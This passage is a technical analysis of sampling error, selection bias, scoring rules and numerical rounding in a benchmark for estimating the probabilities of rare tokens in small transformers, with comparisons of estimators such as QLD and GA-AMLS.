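Each tenfold drop in probability makes the relative error about 3.2 times larger. The error is more than about 7% for targets with fewer than 200 hits, which make up just over half of the benchmark, and more than about 22% for targets with fewer than 20. Parulekar and Liu also give the standard deviation of log10 of the estimate, which is about 1/(ln 10 · √(Np)). At five hits this is 0.19, or a factor of about 1.6 in either direction.

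The errors of different tokens are almost independent. An input that produces one token can't produce another, so the counts are negatively correlated, but the correlation between any two targets is no stronger than −10^-5. The errors of the 256 targets in a set therefore tend to cancel when averaged, which makes an average over many targets more reliable than the value for any one of them.

### Why a symmetric error bar misleads

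For a very large N and a very small p, the binomial distribution is almost the same as the simpler Poisson distribution. With λ = Np for the expected number of hits, the factor (1 − p)^(N − k) approaches e^(−λ) and C(N, k) · p^k approaches λ^k/k!, which gives

Pr[K = k] ≈ λ^k · e^(−λ) / k!

For a token with a true probability of exactly 10^-9, λ is 4.29, and the possible results are as follows.

| Hits | Chance | Measured probability |
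|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4% | 0 |
| 1 | 5.9% | 2.3 × 10^-10 |
| 2 | 12.6% | 4.7 × 10^-10 |
| 3 | 18.0% | 7.0 × 10^-10 |
| 4 | 19.3% | 9.3 × 10^-10 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 1.16 × 10^-9 |
| 6 | 11.9% | 1.40 × 10^-9 |
| 7 | 7.3% | 1.63 × 10^-9 |
| 8 | 3.9% | 1.86 × 10^-9 |
| 9 | 1.9% | 2.10 × 10^-9 |
| 10 or more | 1.3% | 2.33 × 10^-9 or more |

The usual 95% error bar for a count k runs from k − 1.96√k to k + 1.96√k. For five hits, this is 0.6 to 9.4. For one to three hits, the lower end is negative, which is impossible for an expected count. The bar also treats equal distances above and below the count as equally plausible, which is wrong for small counts. For example, 9 and 1 are both four away from five, but a token with an expected count of 9 would get five hits or fewer 12% of the time, while a token with an expected count of 1 would get five or more only 0.4% of the time.

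An exact interval, which the statistician Garwood published in 1936, avoids this problem. Its lower end is the expected count at which five or more hits would have a chance of 2.5%. Its upper end is the expected count at which five or fewer would have a chance of 2.5%. Porter (2025), in *Confidence intervals for the Poisson distribution*, derives a formula for both ends from the chi-squared distribution, which most statistical software includes:

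lower end = ½ · F⁻¹(0.025; 2k), upper end = ½ · F⁻¹(0.975; 2k + 2)

Here F⁻¹(q; ν) is the q-quantile of the chi-squared distribution with ν degrees of freedom. *The shortest confidence interval for Poisson mean* (Zieliński, 2021) lists the intervals for a range of counts up to 100. Dividing their endpoints by 2^32 gives intervals for the token probabilities.

| Hits | Measured probability | 95% interval for expected hits | 95% interval for the probability | Upper end ÷ lower end |
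|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 × 10^-10 | 0.025 to 5.57 | 5.9 × 10^-12 to 1.3 × 10^-9 | 220 |
| 5 | 1.16 × 10^-9 | 1.62 to 11.67 | 3.8 × 10^-10 to 2.7 × 10^-9 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 2.3 × 10^-9 | 4.80 to 18.39 | 1.1 × 10^-9 to 4.3 × 10^-9 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 4.7 × 10^-9 | 12.2 to 30.9 | 2.8 × 10^-9 to 7.2 × 10^-9 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 1.16 × 10^-8 | 37.1 to 65.9 | 8.6 × 10^-9 to 1.5 × 10^-8 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 2.3 × 10^-8 | 81.4 to 121.6 | 1.9 × 10^-8 to 2.8 × 10^-8 | 1.5 |

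The benchmark includes only targets with at least five hits. For a target with exactly five, the true probability could be a third of the reference value or more than twice it.

Statisticians have proposed several other exact intervals. Zieliński recommends the shortest one, which for five hits runs from 1.19 to 10.79. Porter prefers Garwood's, partly because it gives well-behaved p-values. The two differ in length by about 4% at five hits, so the choice hardly matters here.

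Porter notes a common criticism of Garwood's intervals, that they are wider than they need to be. For a token with a probability of exactly 10^-9, Garwood's 95% interval contains the true value in 97.4% of runs. The symmetric bar contains it in 92.3%, and nearly all of its failures are runs with zero or one hit, where the whole bar lies below the true probability. For safety research, underestimating the probability of a rare output is more worrying than overestimating it.

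### Tokens that never appeared

A token with true probability p gets no hits in N samples with probability e^(−Np). This is 5% when Np is 3.0, so for a token with no hits, the 95% upper bound on the probability is 3/2^32, or 7.0 × 10^-10. There is no lower bound above zero. A count of zero does little to distinguish a probability of 10^-10 from one of 10^-12 or zero, since tokens with these probabilities get no hits in 65%, 99.6% and 100% of runs, respectively.

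The bound of 7.0 × 10^-10 applies to a single token picked before the run. Among 48,262 tokens, a few may well have probabilities above it and still get no hits. To be 95% sure that no token with zero hits has a probability above the bound, the bound must be about 3.2 × 10^-9, which is inside the selection window.

The total probability of all the tokens that never appeared is easier to estimate. For a Poisson count K with mean λ, λ · Pr[K = 0] equals Pr[K = 1]. Adding this up over the vocabulary shows that the combined expected count of the unseen tokens is about equal to the number of tokens seen exactly once. For example, if 20 tokens appeared exactly once, the unseen tokens would have a combined probability of about 20/2^32, or 4.7 × 10^-9. This estimate doesn't show how that probability is divided among the unseen tokens, or how many of them are impossible.

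We can prove that some tokens have zero probability without running the model. A token's logit is the product of two lists of 512 numbers: h, the model's final list at the last position, and w, the token's own list in the table that produces the logits. If w is a weighted average of other tokens' lists, then for any h, the token's logit is the same weighted average of those tokens' logits. An average can't exceed its largest number, so this token can never have the highest logit. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, call such tokens unargmaxable.

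"Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice" tests whether any final hidden vector h would give a token a higher logit than every other token. If none would, the token is unargmaxable. The test is a system of linear inequalities, one for each rival token, and a standard solver can either find a solution or prove that none exists. The solver was too slow for a whole vocabulary, so the paper first used a quick search that found a winning h for most tokens. The search starts with the token's own weight vector as h. If another token wins, it moves h to the other side of the boundary where the two would tie, and tries again. The paper found no unargmaxable tokens in seven language models, including GPT-2, but found some in 13 of 143 translation models. Nearly all of these tokens were single characters or garbled fragments of text.

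The number of unargmaxable tokens varies among more recent models. In *Estimating Silenced Tokens in Quantized LLMs*, Pappalardo (2026) found none in Llama-3.2-1B at full precision but 2,233 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Of these, 2,212 have the same list of numbers as another token, so at best they can tie for the highest logit. Rounding the numbers to save memory can create more unargmaxable tokens. In Llama-3.2-1B, rounding to 8 bits created 160 to 284, depending on the rounding scheme.

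Neither paper tested Wu and Hilton's three transformers. Doing so would probably take little compute, since Pappalardo's method takes between a few minutes and a couple of hours on one consumer graphics processor for a vocabulary three times as large. Any token that failed the test would have a probability of exactly zero under every input distribution. A token that passed might still be impossible because, as Pappalardo points out, the model may never produce the winning h from a real input. If the three transformers resemble GPT-2 in this respect, the test would settle few or none of the zero counts.

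### Choosing targets by their measured values

Wu and Hilton used the same counts to choose the targets and to set their reference values. This creates a selection bias, because a token near the lower limit of the window is more likely to become a target if chance has raised its count.

A token with a true probability of 5 × 10^-10, half the lower limit, should not be a target. It gets 2.1 hits on average, but in 6.7% of runs it gets at least the five hits required to become one. Its reference value is then at least 1.16 × 10^-9, which is 2.3 times its true probability.

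The same calculation for other probabilities gives the following results. The last column averages over only the runs in which the token enters the window.

| True probability | Expected hits | Chance of entering the window | Average reference value ÷ true probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-10 | 0.43 | 0.009% | 11.8 |
| 5 × 10^-10 | 2.1 | 6.7% | 2.5 |
| 10^-9 | 4.3 | 43% | 1.45 |
| 2 × 10^-9 | 8.6 | 93% | 1.05 |
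| 5 × 10^-9 | 21 | over 99.99% | 1.00 |

A token with a true probability of exactly 10^-9 falls outside the window 57% of the time, and when it falls inside, its reference value is 45% too high on average. This effect has almost disappeared by 2 × 10^-9 and is negligible at the upper limit of 10^-5, where the sampling error is 0.48%.

The exact intervals are also less reliable for these tokens. Their 95% guarantee applies to all runs, including those in which the token doesn't become a target. For the token at 5 × 10^-10, the interval contains the true value if the count is five, but not if it is six or more. The interval is therefore wrong in about a third of the runs in which this token becomes a target. Porter stresses that a confidence interval describes a measurement and how it would vary over repeated runs, not how probable the different true values are. For a token chosen because of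 its count, the probability that the interval contains the true value can be far from 95%.

There are probably few such targets. If tokens are about as dense just below the lower limit as just above it, roughly 150 of the 5,926 targets have a true probability below 10^-9. Nearly all of these would be among the 1,310 targets with fewer than 20 hits.

### How much bias is left on average

Despite these overestimates, the rarest reference values may not be too high as a group, because the tokens with five hits include both rare tokens that got more hits than expected and more common ones that got fewer. A token with probability 5 × 10^-10 has a 4.4% chance of getting exactly five hits. A token with probability 2 × 10^-9 has a 7.2% chance, and five hits would make its reference value 42% too low. The net bias depends on how many tokens there are of each kind.

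The slope of Wu and Hilton's curves of measured probability against rank shows how many tokens have probabilities in a given range. Where a curve falls slowly, many tokens have similar probabilities. If a curve always fell tenfold over the same number of ranks, every tenfold range of probability would contain the same number of tokens.

In that case, the net bias would be zero. Equal numbers in every tenfold range mean that the density of tokens with expected count λ is proportional to 1/λ. Multiplying this by the chance of k hits, which is proportional to λ^k · e^(−λ), gives

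λ^(k − 1) · e^(−λ)

This is a gamma distribution with a mean of k. Tokens with five hits would have a true expected count of five on average, but the median would be 4.7, so slightly more than half of them would be below five.

The real curves flatten slightly towards the rare end, where the targets, pooled over all models and distributions, are almost twice as dense as at the common end. If the number of tokens per tenfold range grows by a factor of 10^s with each tenfold drop in probability, the density is proportional to λ^(−1 − s) and the average true count becomes k − s. The exponent s is about 0.1 over the whole window and up to 0.17 between the two rarest bands in Parulekar and Liu's breakdown. Tokens with five hits would then have an average true count of 4.8 to 4.9, so their reference values are about 2 to 4% too high. At 20 hits, the bias is below 1%.

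This is small beside the random error of about 45% for a token with five hits. The estimate assumes that the trend continues below the window, and pooling may hide differences between the 24 curves. Someone with the counts for every token could check each curve separately, using a more general form of the rule for unseen tokens:

average true count of tokens with k hits ≈ (k + 1) · n(k + 1) / n(k)

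where n(k) is the number of tokens with exactly k hits. If 20 tokens had five hits and 16 had six, the tokens with five hits would have a true average of about 6 × 16/20 = 4.8. For hex inputs, where the larger models have few tokens in the window, this ratio would itself be very noisy.

### Splitting the sample

Researchers could remove the selection bias by choosing the targets from the first 2^31 inputs and taking the reference values only from the other 2^31. The two halves are independent, so a token that got extra hits by chance in the first half would be no more likely to get extra hits in the second.

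This would still let in some rarer tokens. With the 2^31 inputs in the first half, a token needs three hits to reach a measured probability of 10^-9, and one with a true probability of 5 × 10^-10 would get that many about 9% of the time. But it would average 1.07 hits in the second half, so its reference value would be right on average instead of at least 2.3 times too high.

However, measuring with only half of the inputs increases the random error. For tokens with probability 10^-9, the relative standard error rises from 48% to 68%. About 12% of such tokens would get no hits in the second half, so their reference value would be zero, which a score that takes its logarithm can't use. Choosing tokens from the existing run and measuring them with a fresh run of 2^32 inputs would keep the error at 48% but double the total computation.

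The existing sample can be split without running the model again, even if nobody recorded which half each hit came from. The order of the random inputs carries no information, so a program can independently assign each hit to either half with equal probability. The result has essentially the same statistical properties as an actual split. The program needs counts for the whole vocabulary, because tokens outside the window in the full run may fall inside it in the first half.

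Averaged over many tokens, though, the bias seems to be only a few percent even at five hits. Splitting therefore seems worthwhile mainly for research on individual tokens near the lower limit. For the benchmark as a whole, the larger random error from splitting would probably do more harm than the bias.

### How many samples would be enough?

Setting the relative standard error 1/√(Np) equal to a chosen value e and solving for N gives

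N = 1/(p · e²)

Equivalently, the token has to appear about 1/e² times to get a relative error of e. A 10% error takes about 100 appearances, however rare the token is, but a rarer token needs more runs to appear that often.

| Relative standard error | Expected hits needed | Runs needed at 10^-8 | Runs needed at 10^-9 | Multiple of 2^32 at 10^-9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 4 × 10^8 | 4 × 10^9 | 0.93 |
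| 20% | 25 | 2.5 × 10^9 | 2.5 × 10^10 | 5.8 |
| 10% | 100 | 10^10 | 10^11 | 23 |
| 5% | 400 | 4 × 10^10 | 4 × 10^11 | 93 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 10^12 | 10^13 | 2,300 |

Measuring a probability of 10^-9 to within 10% would take 10^11 forward passes, about 23 times as many as Wu and Hilton used for each pair of model and distribution. All 24 pairs would take 2.4 trillion forward passes instead of 103 billion. Halving the error always takes four times as many forward passes.

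Keeping the existing run and dropping the rarest targets would take less compute. With 2^32 inputs, the error is 10% at a probability of 2.3 × 10^-8 and larger for rarer targets. Limiting the error to 10% would therefore remove roughly 2,500 of the 5,926 targets, including most of the two rarest powers of ten.

Parulekar and Liu repeated their comparison of estimators with milder cut-offs to check how far the noise affected it. They kept only the targets with at least 20 hits, and then only those with at least 50, which by their calculation limits the error to about 22% and 14% respectively. These cut-offs reduce the random error, but they also select tokens by their measured values. A token with an expected count of exactly 20 passes the lower cut-off 53% of the time, and when it does, its reference value is 17% too high on average. This is still smaller than the corresponding overestimate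 at the original limit, which is 45%.

Researchers can also increase precision gradually by adding together the counts from separate runs. A second run of 2^32 inputs with new random numbers would reduce the error at 10^-9 from 48% to 34%, and about 22 further runs would reduce it to 10%. Porter warns that averaging the confidence intervals of separate experiments can give poor results if it ignores the underlying Poisson distributions. Adding the raw hit counts and calculating one interval from the total avoids this problem, so anyone who repeats the run should publish the counts as well as the probabilities.

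## Does the error change which estimation method looks best?

Sampling error in the reference probabilities has little effect on which of the methods published so far looks best. The choice of scoring rule and the mix of rarer and more common targets matter far more. Sampling error would start to matter if estimates came within about 20 to 50% of the true values.

### The methods

Wu and Hilton's two importance samplers, ITGIS and MHIS, use the model's gradients to choose which inputs to try. Their recombination method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each internal state into a part that drives the target's logit and a remainder, then combines every such part with every remainder.

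Parulekar and Liu's method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. It starts with 2,000 internal states and keeps the 40% in which the target's logit comes closest to being the highest. It copies these, changes the copies at random within a fitted probability distribution, and repeats until the target's logit is the highest. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept. At 40% per stage, estimating a probability of 10^-9 takes about 23 stages.

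### Two scoring rules, two rankings

A loss function scores each estimate by its distance from the reference. Wu and Hilton's main loss is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

where p is the reference probability and q is the estimate. A perfect match scores zero. An estimate 1,000 times too low scores 992, but one 1,000 times too high scores only 5.9. Parulekar and Liu introduced a loss with adjustable asymmetry. In its symmetric setting, leaving out a tiny term that keeps the loss finite when q is zero, it works out as

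2 · (√(p/q) + √(q/p) − 2)

Both of those errors then score 59.

The methods rank differently under the two settings. In the one-layer model, GA-AMLS has an average symmetric loss of 17 and QLD has 67. When Parulekar and Liu set their loss to match Wu and Hilton's formula, again apart from the tiny term, GA-AMLS has a loss of 670 and QLD has 7.9. QLD tends to overestimate, which that formula penalizes only lightly, while GA-AMLS sometimes gives an estimate that is far too low.

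How the importance samplers rank also depends on the scoring. Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling did better overall than activation extrapolation, the family that includes QLD. Before scoring, they replaced each estimate q with a·q^c + b, choosing a, b and c to fit the reference values. The constant b turns an estimate of zero into a small positive number. Parulekar and Liu object that this fit requires known probabilities, which nobody would have for a deployed model. They scored the estimates without it, and in the one-layer model the importance samplers' average symmetric losses were 225 and 456.

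Parulekar and Liu scored all four methods against the same reference values in both settings, so error in those values can't explain why the ranking of QLD and GA-AMLS reverses.

### Removing the noisiest targets

Parulekar and Liu used cut-offs at 20 and 50 hits to test whether noise affected their comparison. The 20-hit cut-off removes 480 of the 2,048 targets (23%) in the one-layer model and 21 to 22% in the other two models. They also broke down the symmetric loss by hit count, pooling the eight input distributions. Each cell below gives the average loss for QLD, then for GA-AMLS.

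| Hits | Largest typical reference error | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 19 | 45% | 138.6 / 18.2 | 108.0 / 18.5 | 95.3 / 18.6 |
| 20 to 49 | 22% | 96.1 / 18.6 | 76.0 / 17.4 | 71.6 / 16.2 |
| 50 to 199 | 14% | 72.8 / 16.2 | 50.6 / 20.7 | 44.7 / 12.3 |
| 200 to 1,999 | 7% | 34.3 / 20.7 | 36.1 / 28.4 | 33.5 / 20.5 |
| 2,000 or more | 2% | 14.4 / 13.3 | 14.9 / 89.2 | 9.9 / 30.7 |

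GA-AMLS has the lower loss in every band below 2,000 hits. Above that, QLD has the lower loss in the two- and four-layer models, and GA-AMLS has only a slightly lower loss in the one-layer model.

Weighting these averages by the number of targets in each band shows how the cut-offs affect the overall result. Each cell again gives QLD's loss first, then GA-AMLS's.

| Targets kept | Number | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
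|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5,926 | 67.3 / 17.3 | 53.0 / 39.8 | 47.1 / 21.0 |
| At least 20 hits | 4,616 | 45.5 / 17.0 | 38.3 / 45.5 | 33.8 / 21.6 |
| At least 50 hits | 3,898 | 36.7 / 16.8 | 31.1 / 50.8 | 26.6 / 22.6 |

In the two-layer model, the lower cut-off alone puts QLD ahead. GA-AMLS still leads in the other two, but its lead in the four-layer model shrinks from 26 points to 4. Parulekar and Liu therefore don't claim that GA-AMLS is better in every model under symmetric scoring.

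They also tried two scores that give rarer targets more weight. A target with a tenth of the probability counts ten times as much under the milder score and a hundred times as much under the stronger one. GA-AMLS stayed ahead of QLD under both, even when only targets with at least 50 hits were included. These scores are more sensitive to noise because the weights come from the reference probabilities. If chance halves a target's hit count, its weight doubles under the milder score and quadruples under the stronger one. The 50-hit cut-off limits this problem, so the result is fairly good evidence that GA-AMLS handles the rarer targets better.

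### Is the change due to noise or to rarity?

Requiring a minimum number of hits removes the targets with the noisiest reference values, but these are also the rarest targets. If the ranking of methods then changes, it could be because noise had distorted the original ranking, or because the methods differ in how well they handle very rare tokens.

The sizes of the losses strongly suggest that the gap between the methods comes from the rarity of the outputs rather than from error in the reference values. In the one-layer model, QLD's average loss of 139 in the lowest band is what it would score if every estimate were about 5,000 times too high. GA-AMLS's loss of 18 is equivalent to every estimate being off by a factor of about 120 in either direction. For QLD to score 18 with the same estimates, the reference values would have to be about 40 times too low throughout the band. A reference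 value based on five hits is typically off by a factor of about 1.6, and it can be too high or too low.

QLD's loss also keeps falling in the higher bands, where the reference values contain little noise. It drops by more than half between the top two bands in all three models, although the reference error is already 7% or less. This fits Parulekar and Liu's observation that QLD overestimates most for the rarest tokens.

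GA-AMLS's poor result in the two-layer model comes largely from one input distribution. The hex inputs account for 159 of that model's 1,951 targets but 56% of GA-AMLS's total symmetric loss. Parulekar and Liu traced its worst underestimates on these inputs to the distribution it fits to the internal states. On 12 hex targets, their usual fitted distribution gave one estimate that was at least 1,000 times too low, while a normal distribution, which makes extreme values much less likely, gave 11. No plausible error in the reference values could produce such a difference.

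The weight given to hex also matters. Parulekar and Liu's main comparison gives each input distribution equal weight, however few targets it has. The two methods nearly tie by that measure in the two-layer model, at 54 for QLD and 51 for GA-AMLS. Giving each target equal weight widens the gap to 13 points, even though no estimate or reference value changes.

Researchers could separate noise from rarity by adding noise to the well-measured targets. For a target with 2,000 hits, they could keep each hit with probability 1/400, then multiply the remaining count by 400. The new reference value would be about as noisy as one based on five hits, but the token would be no rarer. If the ranking of the methods stayed the same, noise would not be the explanation. They could repeat the test many times with different random numbers, without any new forward passes.

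### How large is the noise beside the estimators' errors?

Parulekar and Liu compare the reference noise with the estimators' errors in log10 units, where an error of 1 means a factor of ten. The reference noise is at most 0.19, for targets with five hits. To measure the estimators' errors, they ran GA-AMLS and QLD five times on each of 264 targets. Within each combination of model and distribution, the standard deviation of the errors across tokens was 0.6 to 1.8 for QLD and 0.7 to 3.1 for GA-AMLS. These values range from a factor of 4 to a factor of more than 1,000.

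Independent errors combine by adding their squares, so even if every target had only five hits, removing the reference noise would reduce a spread from 0.6 to 0.57. With the benchmark's actual mix of targets, the reduction would be about 1%.

Repeated runs of the same estimator on the same token gave nearly the same answer. Variation between these runs made up at most 1.2% of the total variance in any setting, so it isn't the main cause of the spread. The repeated runs don't test the reference values, because all five runs for a token use the same reference value.

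The effect of noise on Wu and Hilton's loss is also easy to calculate. Suppose a perfect estimator gives the true probability of every token. It would still have a positive loss, called the noise floor, because the reference values are slightly wrong. For a token with λ expected hits and K actual hits, p/q is K/λ. When a ratio x is close to 1, x − ln x − 1 is approximately (x − 1)²/2. The average of (K/λ − 1)² is 1/λ, so

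noise floor ≈ 1/(2λ)

At a probability of 10^-9, λ is 4.3 and the floor is about 0.12. The approximation ignores the chance of zero hits, which would make the loss infinite, but only tokens with at least five hits become targets. Averaging exactly over those counts gives a floor of 0.10. The floor falls tenfold with each tenfold rise in probability, to about 0.012 at 10^-8 and 0.0012 at 10^-7. If hit counts are spread evenly on a log scale within each of Parulekar and Liu's bands, the floor averages about 0.02 over the whole benchmark.

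Wu and Hilton report losses from 0.55 to 2.99. Using the same well-chosen estimate for every target would give a loss of about 2.6, so the worst results are no better than a constant guess. The lowest loss is almost 30 times the average noise floor.

The floor also has little effect on rankings, because it adds about the same amount to every method's loss. If methods A and B give estimates a and b for the same token, the difference between their losses is

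p · (1/a − 1/b) + ln(a/b)

The reference p appears only once in the measured difference between the two methods, multiplied by a number that doesn't depend on it. If p is right on average, the difference is too. Noise makes the difference less certain for each token but doesn't systematically favour either method. Selection bias slightly weakens this argument, because reference values near the lower limit are a few percent too high on average, which favours methods that overestimate.

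### When would the published references stop being good enough?

Suppose an estimator is too high by a factor r for half the targets and too low by the same factor for the rest. Its average loss against the true probabilities is (r + 1/r)/2 − 1. Researchers would measure this loss plus the noise floor.

| Typical error of the estimator | Loss without noise | Share of measured loss due to noise, whole benchmark | Same share, tokens at 10^-9 |
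|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 0.67 | 3% | 15% |
| Factor of 2 | 0.25 | 7% | 32% |
| Factor of 1.5 | 0.083 | 19% | 58% |
| Factor of 1.2 | 0.017 | 55% | 87% |
| Factor of 1.1 | 0.0045 | 81% | 96% |

Wu and Hilton's best reported loss, 0.55, corresponds to an error of a factor of about 2.7. Noise would make up a tenth of the average score only once an estimator had cut that loss to about a third. If its typical error fell to 20%, noise would make up more than half, and the score would no longer measure the method's accuracy. For the rarest tokens, this would already happen at an error of around 50 to 60%.

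As methods improve, their rankings would stay reliable for longer than their scores, because random errors in the reference values largely cancel across many targets. If one method had a typical error of 20% and another had 10%, their true losses would differ by 0.012, while reference noise would typically shift the measured difference by about 0.002 on a set of 256 targets. The published values could still show which method was better, even though most of each score would be noise. Once the methods' typical errors fell to a few percent, the selection bias would be about as large as the differences between methods, and researchers would need new reference values for the rarest targets.

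### Why a mean is easier to measure

The noise is much less of a problem in WhestBench, a 2026 contest run by ARC and the machine-learning competition platform AIcrowd. Contestants receive the weights of small untrained networks and estimate the average output of each final-layer neuron over random inputs. The score is the mean squared error, multiplied by a factor that rewards using less computation.

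The reference values are averages over 10^9 random inputs to each network. According to AIcrowd's *How Ground Truth Is Generated*, a neuron's output has a variance of about 0.18, so even a perfect estimator would have a mean squared error of 0.18/10^9, or about 2 × 10^-10. Covariance propagation, a baseline method that calculates how means and covariances change from layer to layer, has an error of about 3.7 × 10^-5, nearly 200,000 times as large.

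The best contestants' errors have come much closer to the noise in the reference values. In the contest's first main phase, plain sampling within the computing budget had an error of 6.5 × 10^-7. skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, reduced this to 2.4 × 10^-7 by replacing the random inputs with a fixed, evenly spread set. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) reports that the leading entry at the end of that phase had an error of 3.6 × 10^-8. The census also gives a higher figure for the reference noise, about 7.5 × 10^-10, but the leading entry's error is still 48 times that. The organisers removed two entries with errors of a few times 10^-9, low enough that the reference noise would have begun to matter.

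The contest's reference values are more precise despite a smaller relative sampling budget. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) puts that budget at about 15,000 times a contestant's, compared with a ratio of 65,536 for each of Wu and Hilton's targets.

The difference is in how much information each sample provides. The relative error of an average over N samples is the standard deviation of one sample divided by the mean and by √N. WhestBench scales its random weights so that the average squared output stays near 1. With a variance of 0.18, a typical mean is about 0.9 and the standard deviation is about 0.42. One sample is therefore usually within about 50% of the right answer, and 10^9 samples give a relative error of about 0.0015%.

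For a rare token, each sample is a 1 if the model outputs the token and a 0 if it doesn't. At a probability of 10^-9, the mean is 10^-9 and the standard deviation is about 3 × 10^-5, or 32,000 times the mean. Almost every sample is a 0, so the relative error is still 100% after 10^9 samples. Matching the relative precision of WhestBench's means would take about 4.5 billion times as many samples.

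The contest's scoring also helps because it measures absolute error. A neuron that is active on only one input in a billion would be just as hard to measure in relative terms, but an estimate of zero would usually add almost no error to the score. Absolute error would be useless for comparing estimates of rare tokens. For a token with probability 10^-9, a method that always answered zero would have a squared error of only 10^-18, far below the noise floor in WhestBench, while providing no information about the token.

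## Which errors would more samples not remove?

Running more inputs reduces sampling error, but not errors that affect every run in the same way. Rounding in the computer's arithmetic can change which token the model outputs, and a poor random number generator can produce some inputs too often or never. Exhaustive enumeration avoids the random number generator problem, but rounding errors remain because enumeration, like sampling, measures the model as a particular machine runs it rather than as a mathematical formula.

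### How rounding changes an output

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

The order in which a graphics processor adds numbers depends partly on the batch size, which is the number of inputs it handles at once. The same input can therefore get slightly different logits alone than in a batch of 32. If the top two tokens are nearly tied, this difference can change which one has the highest logit.

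*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) measured such flips in Qwen2.5-0.5B. It compared 32,640 next-token predictions with each text run alone and in batches of 32, using three number formats.

| Format | Approximate decimal digits | Typical change in the gap between the top two logits | Flips | Share of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single precision (fp32) | 7 | 0.000012 | 0 | 0% |
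| Half precision (fp16) | 3 | 0.011 | 45 | 0.14% |
| bfloat16 (bf16) | 2 | 0.084 | 320 | 0.98% |

Running the texts alone a second time changed nothing, so the flips came from batching. In a separate half-precision run, all 62 flips were among the 4.3% of predictions where the gap was below 0.05.

Larger models behave similarly. In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) found flips in 0.3 to 1.3% of bfloat16 predictions across five models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. In four of the five, the two tokens that swapped were always near the top of the ranking. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) varied the batch size and the type and number of graphics processors, and found that results were almost perfectly reproducible in single precision but unstable in bfloat16. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*,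 Du, Khan and Zhou (2026) compared bfloat16 with half precision on the same hardware and showed that changing the format alone can also change the output.

If the output depends on the batch as well as the input, the target probability is well defined only once the format, hardware and batch size are fixed. Even then, the two brute-force methods might give slightly different values. An enumeration that processes shared prefixes only once divides the arithmetic differently from a program that runs each input in full, so it may round differently.

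### Why the effect on a rare count is probably small

A flip changes a target's count only if the target is one of the two nearly tied tokens, which is very rare. A flip rate of 1% would mean about 43 million flips in 2^32 runs, but almost none of them would affect the counts of the rarest targets, which have probabilities of about one in a billion and only five hits.

Let g be the target's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so that the model outputs the target when g is above 0. For a rare target, g is nearly always far below 0. Suppose that around 0 the tail of its distribution shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) every c logits:

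Pr[g > s] = p · e^(−s/c)

If rounding raises g by d on every input, all inputs with g above −d become hits. The measured probability is then

p · e^(d/c) ≈ p · (1 + d/c)

so the count rises by a fraction of about d/c. With c = 1 and d = 0.01, a target with 1,000 hits would gain about ten.

This applies when rounding always shifts g in the same direction. If rounding raises g as often as it lowers it, the effects mostly cancel. For normally distributed changes with standard deviation d, the average effect is only about d²/(2c²).

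Nobody seems to have published values of c for the benchmark's models. If g were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 logits, c would be about 0.45 for a target with probability 10^-5 and 0.33 for one with probability 10^-9. The next table uses Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's typical changes as d, although those changes come from a different model.

| Format | Same direction, c = 1 | Same direction, c = 0.3 | Random direction, c = 0.3 |
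|---|---|---|---|
| Single precision | 0.001% | 0.004% | under 0.0001% |
| Half precision | 1.1% | 3.5% | 0.06% |
| bfloat16 | 8% | 28% | 4% |

The sampling error in the published values ranges from about 0.5% to 50%, so rounding error in single precision is negligible. Rounding in half precision could matter for the more common targets. In bfloat16, a consistent shift from rounding could exceed the sampling error for all but the rarest targets.

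A consistent shift is plausible in the lower-precision formats, because rounding the model's weights changes the target's row in the final table in the same way for every input. The measured changes are between two batch sizes in the same format, so the difference from exact arithmetic may be larger. Exact ties add another bias if the program breaks them by position in the vocabulary, since it would then favour the same token every time. In the bfloat16 measurements, the gap changed in steps of about 0.06, so with c = 1 there would be roughly 6 exact ties involving the target for every 100 hits.

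The argument fails for a token whose logit is only ever the highest by a tiny margin, because its c is tiny too. In the extreme case, a token can at best tie for the highest logit, like the duplicates that Pappalardo found in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and its count depends entirely on rounding and the tie-breaking rule.

### Can the generator produce the right inputs?

A program can draw a random token by laying the tokens' probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, drawing a random number in that range, and taking the token whose segment contains it. The hex distribution needs 32 draws for each of 2^32 inputs, or about 1.4 × 10^11 draws in total. A generator that repeated itself after 2^32 numbers would produce only 134 million different inputs, each 32 times. PyTorch, the software library that TransformerLens runs on, has generators that produce far more numbers before repeating.

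The spacing of the random numbers is a more realistic concern. The source code reproduced in *uniform_real Class* shows that the numbers from *torch.rand* lie on a grid, although PyTorch's documentation describes them as uniform between 0 and 1. In single precision, the code divides a random 24-bit integer by 2^24, so every result is a multiple of 2^-24, or about 6 × 10^-8. The number of grid points in a token's segment determines how often the program draws that token.

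| Intended token probability | Average grid points in its segment | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-5 | 168 | 0.5% too low or 0.1% too high |
| 10^-6 | 16.8 | 5% too low or 1% too high |
| 10^-7 | 1.7 | 40% too low or 19% too high |
| 10^-8 | 0.17 | zero, or six times too high |

Some of PyTorch's GPU routines use finer steps near 0. This doesn't help tokens in the upper half of the line, because single-precision numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 2^-24 apart.

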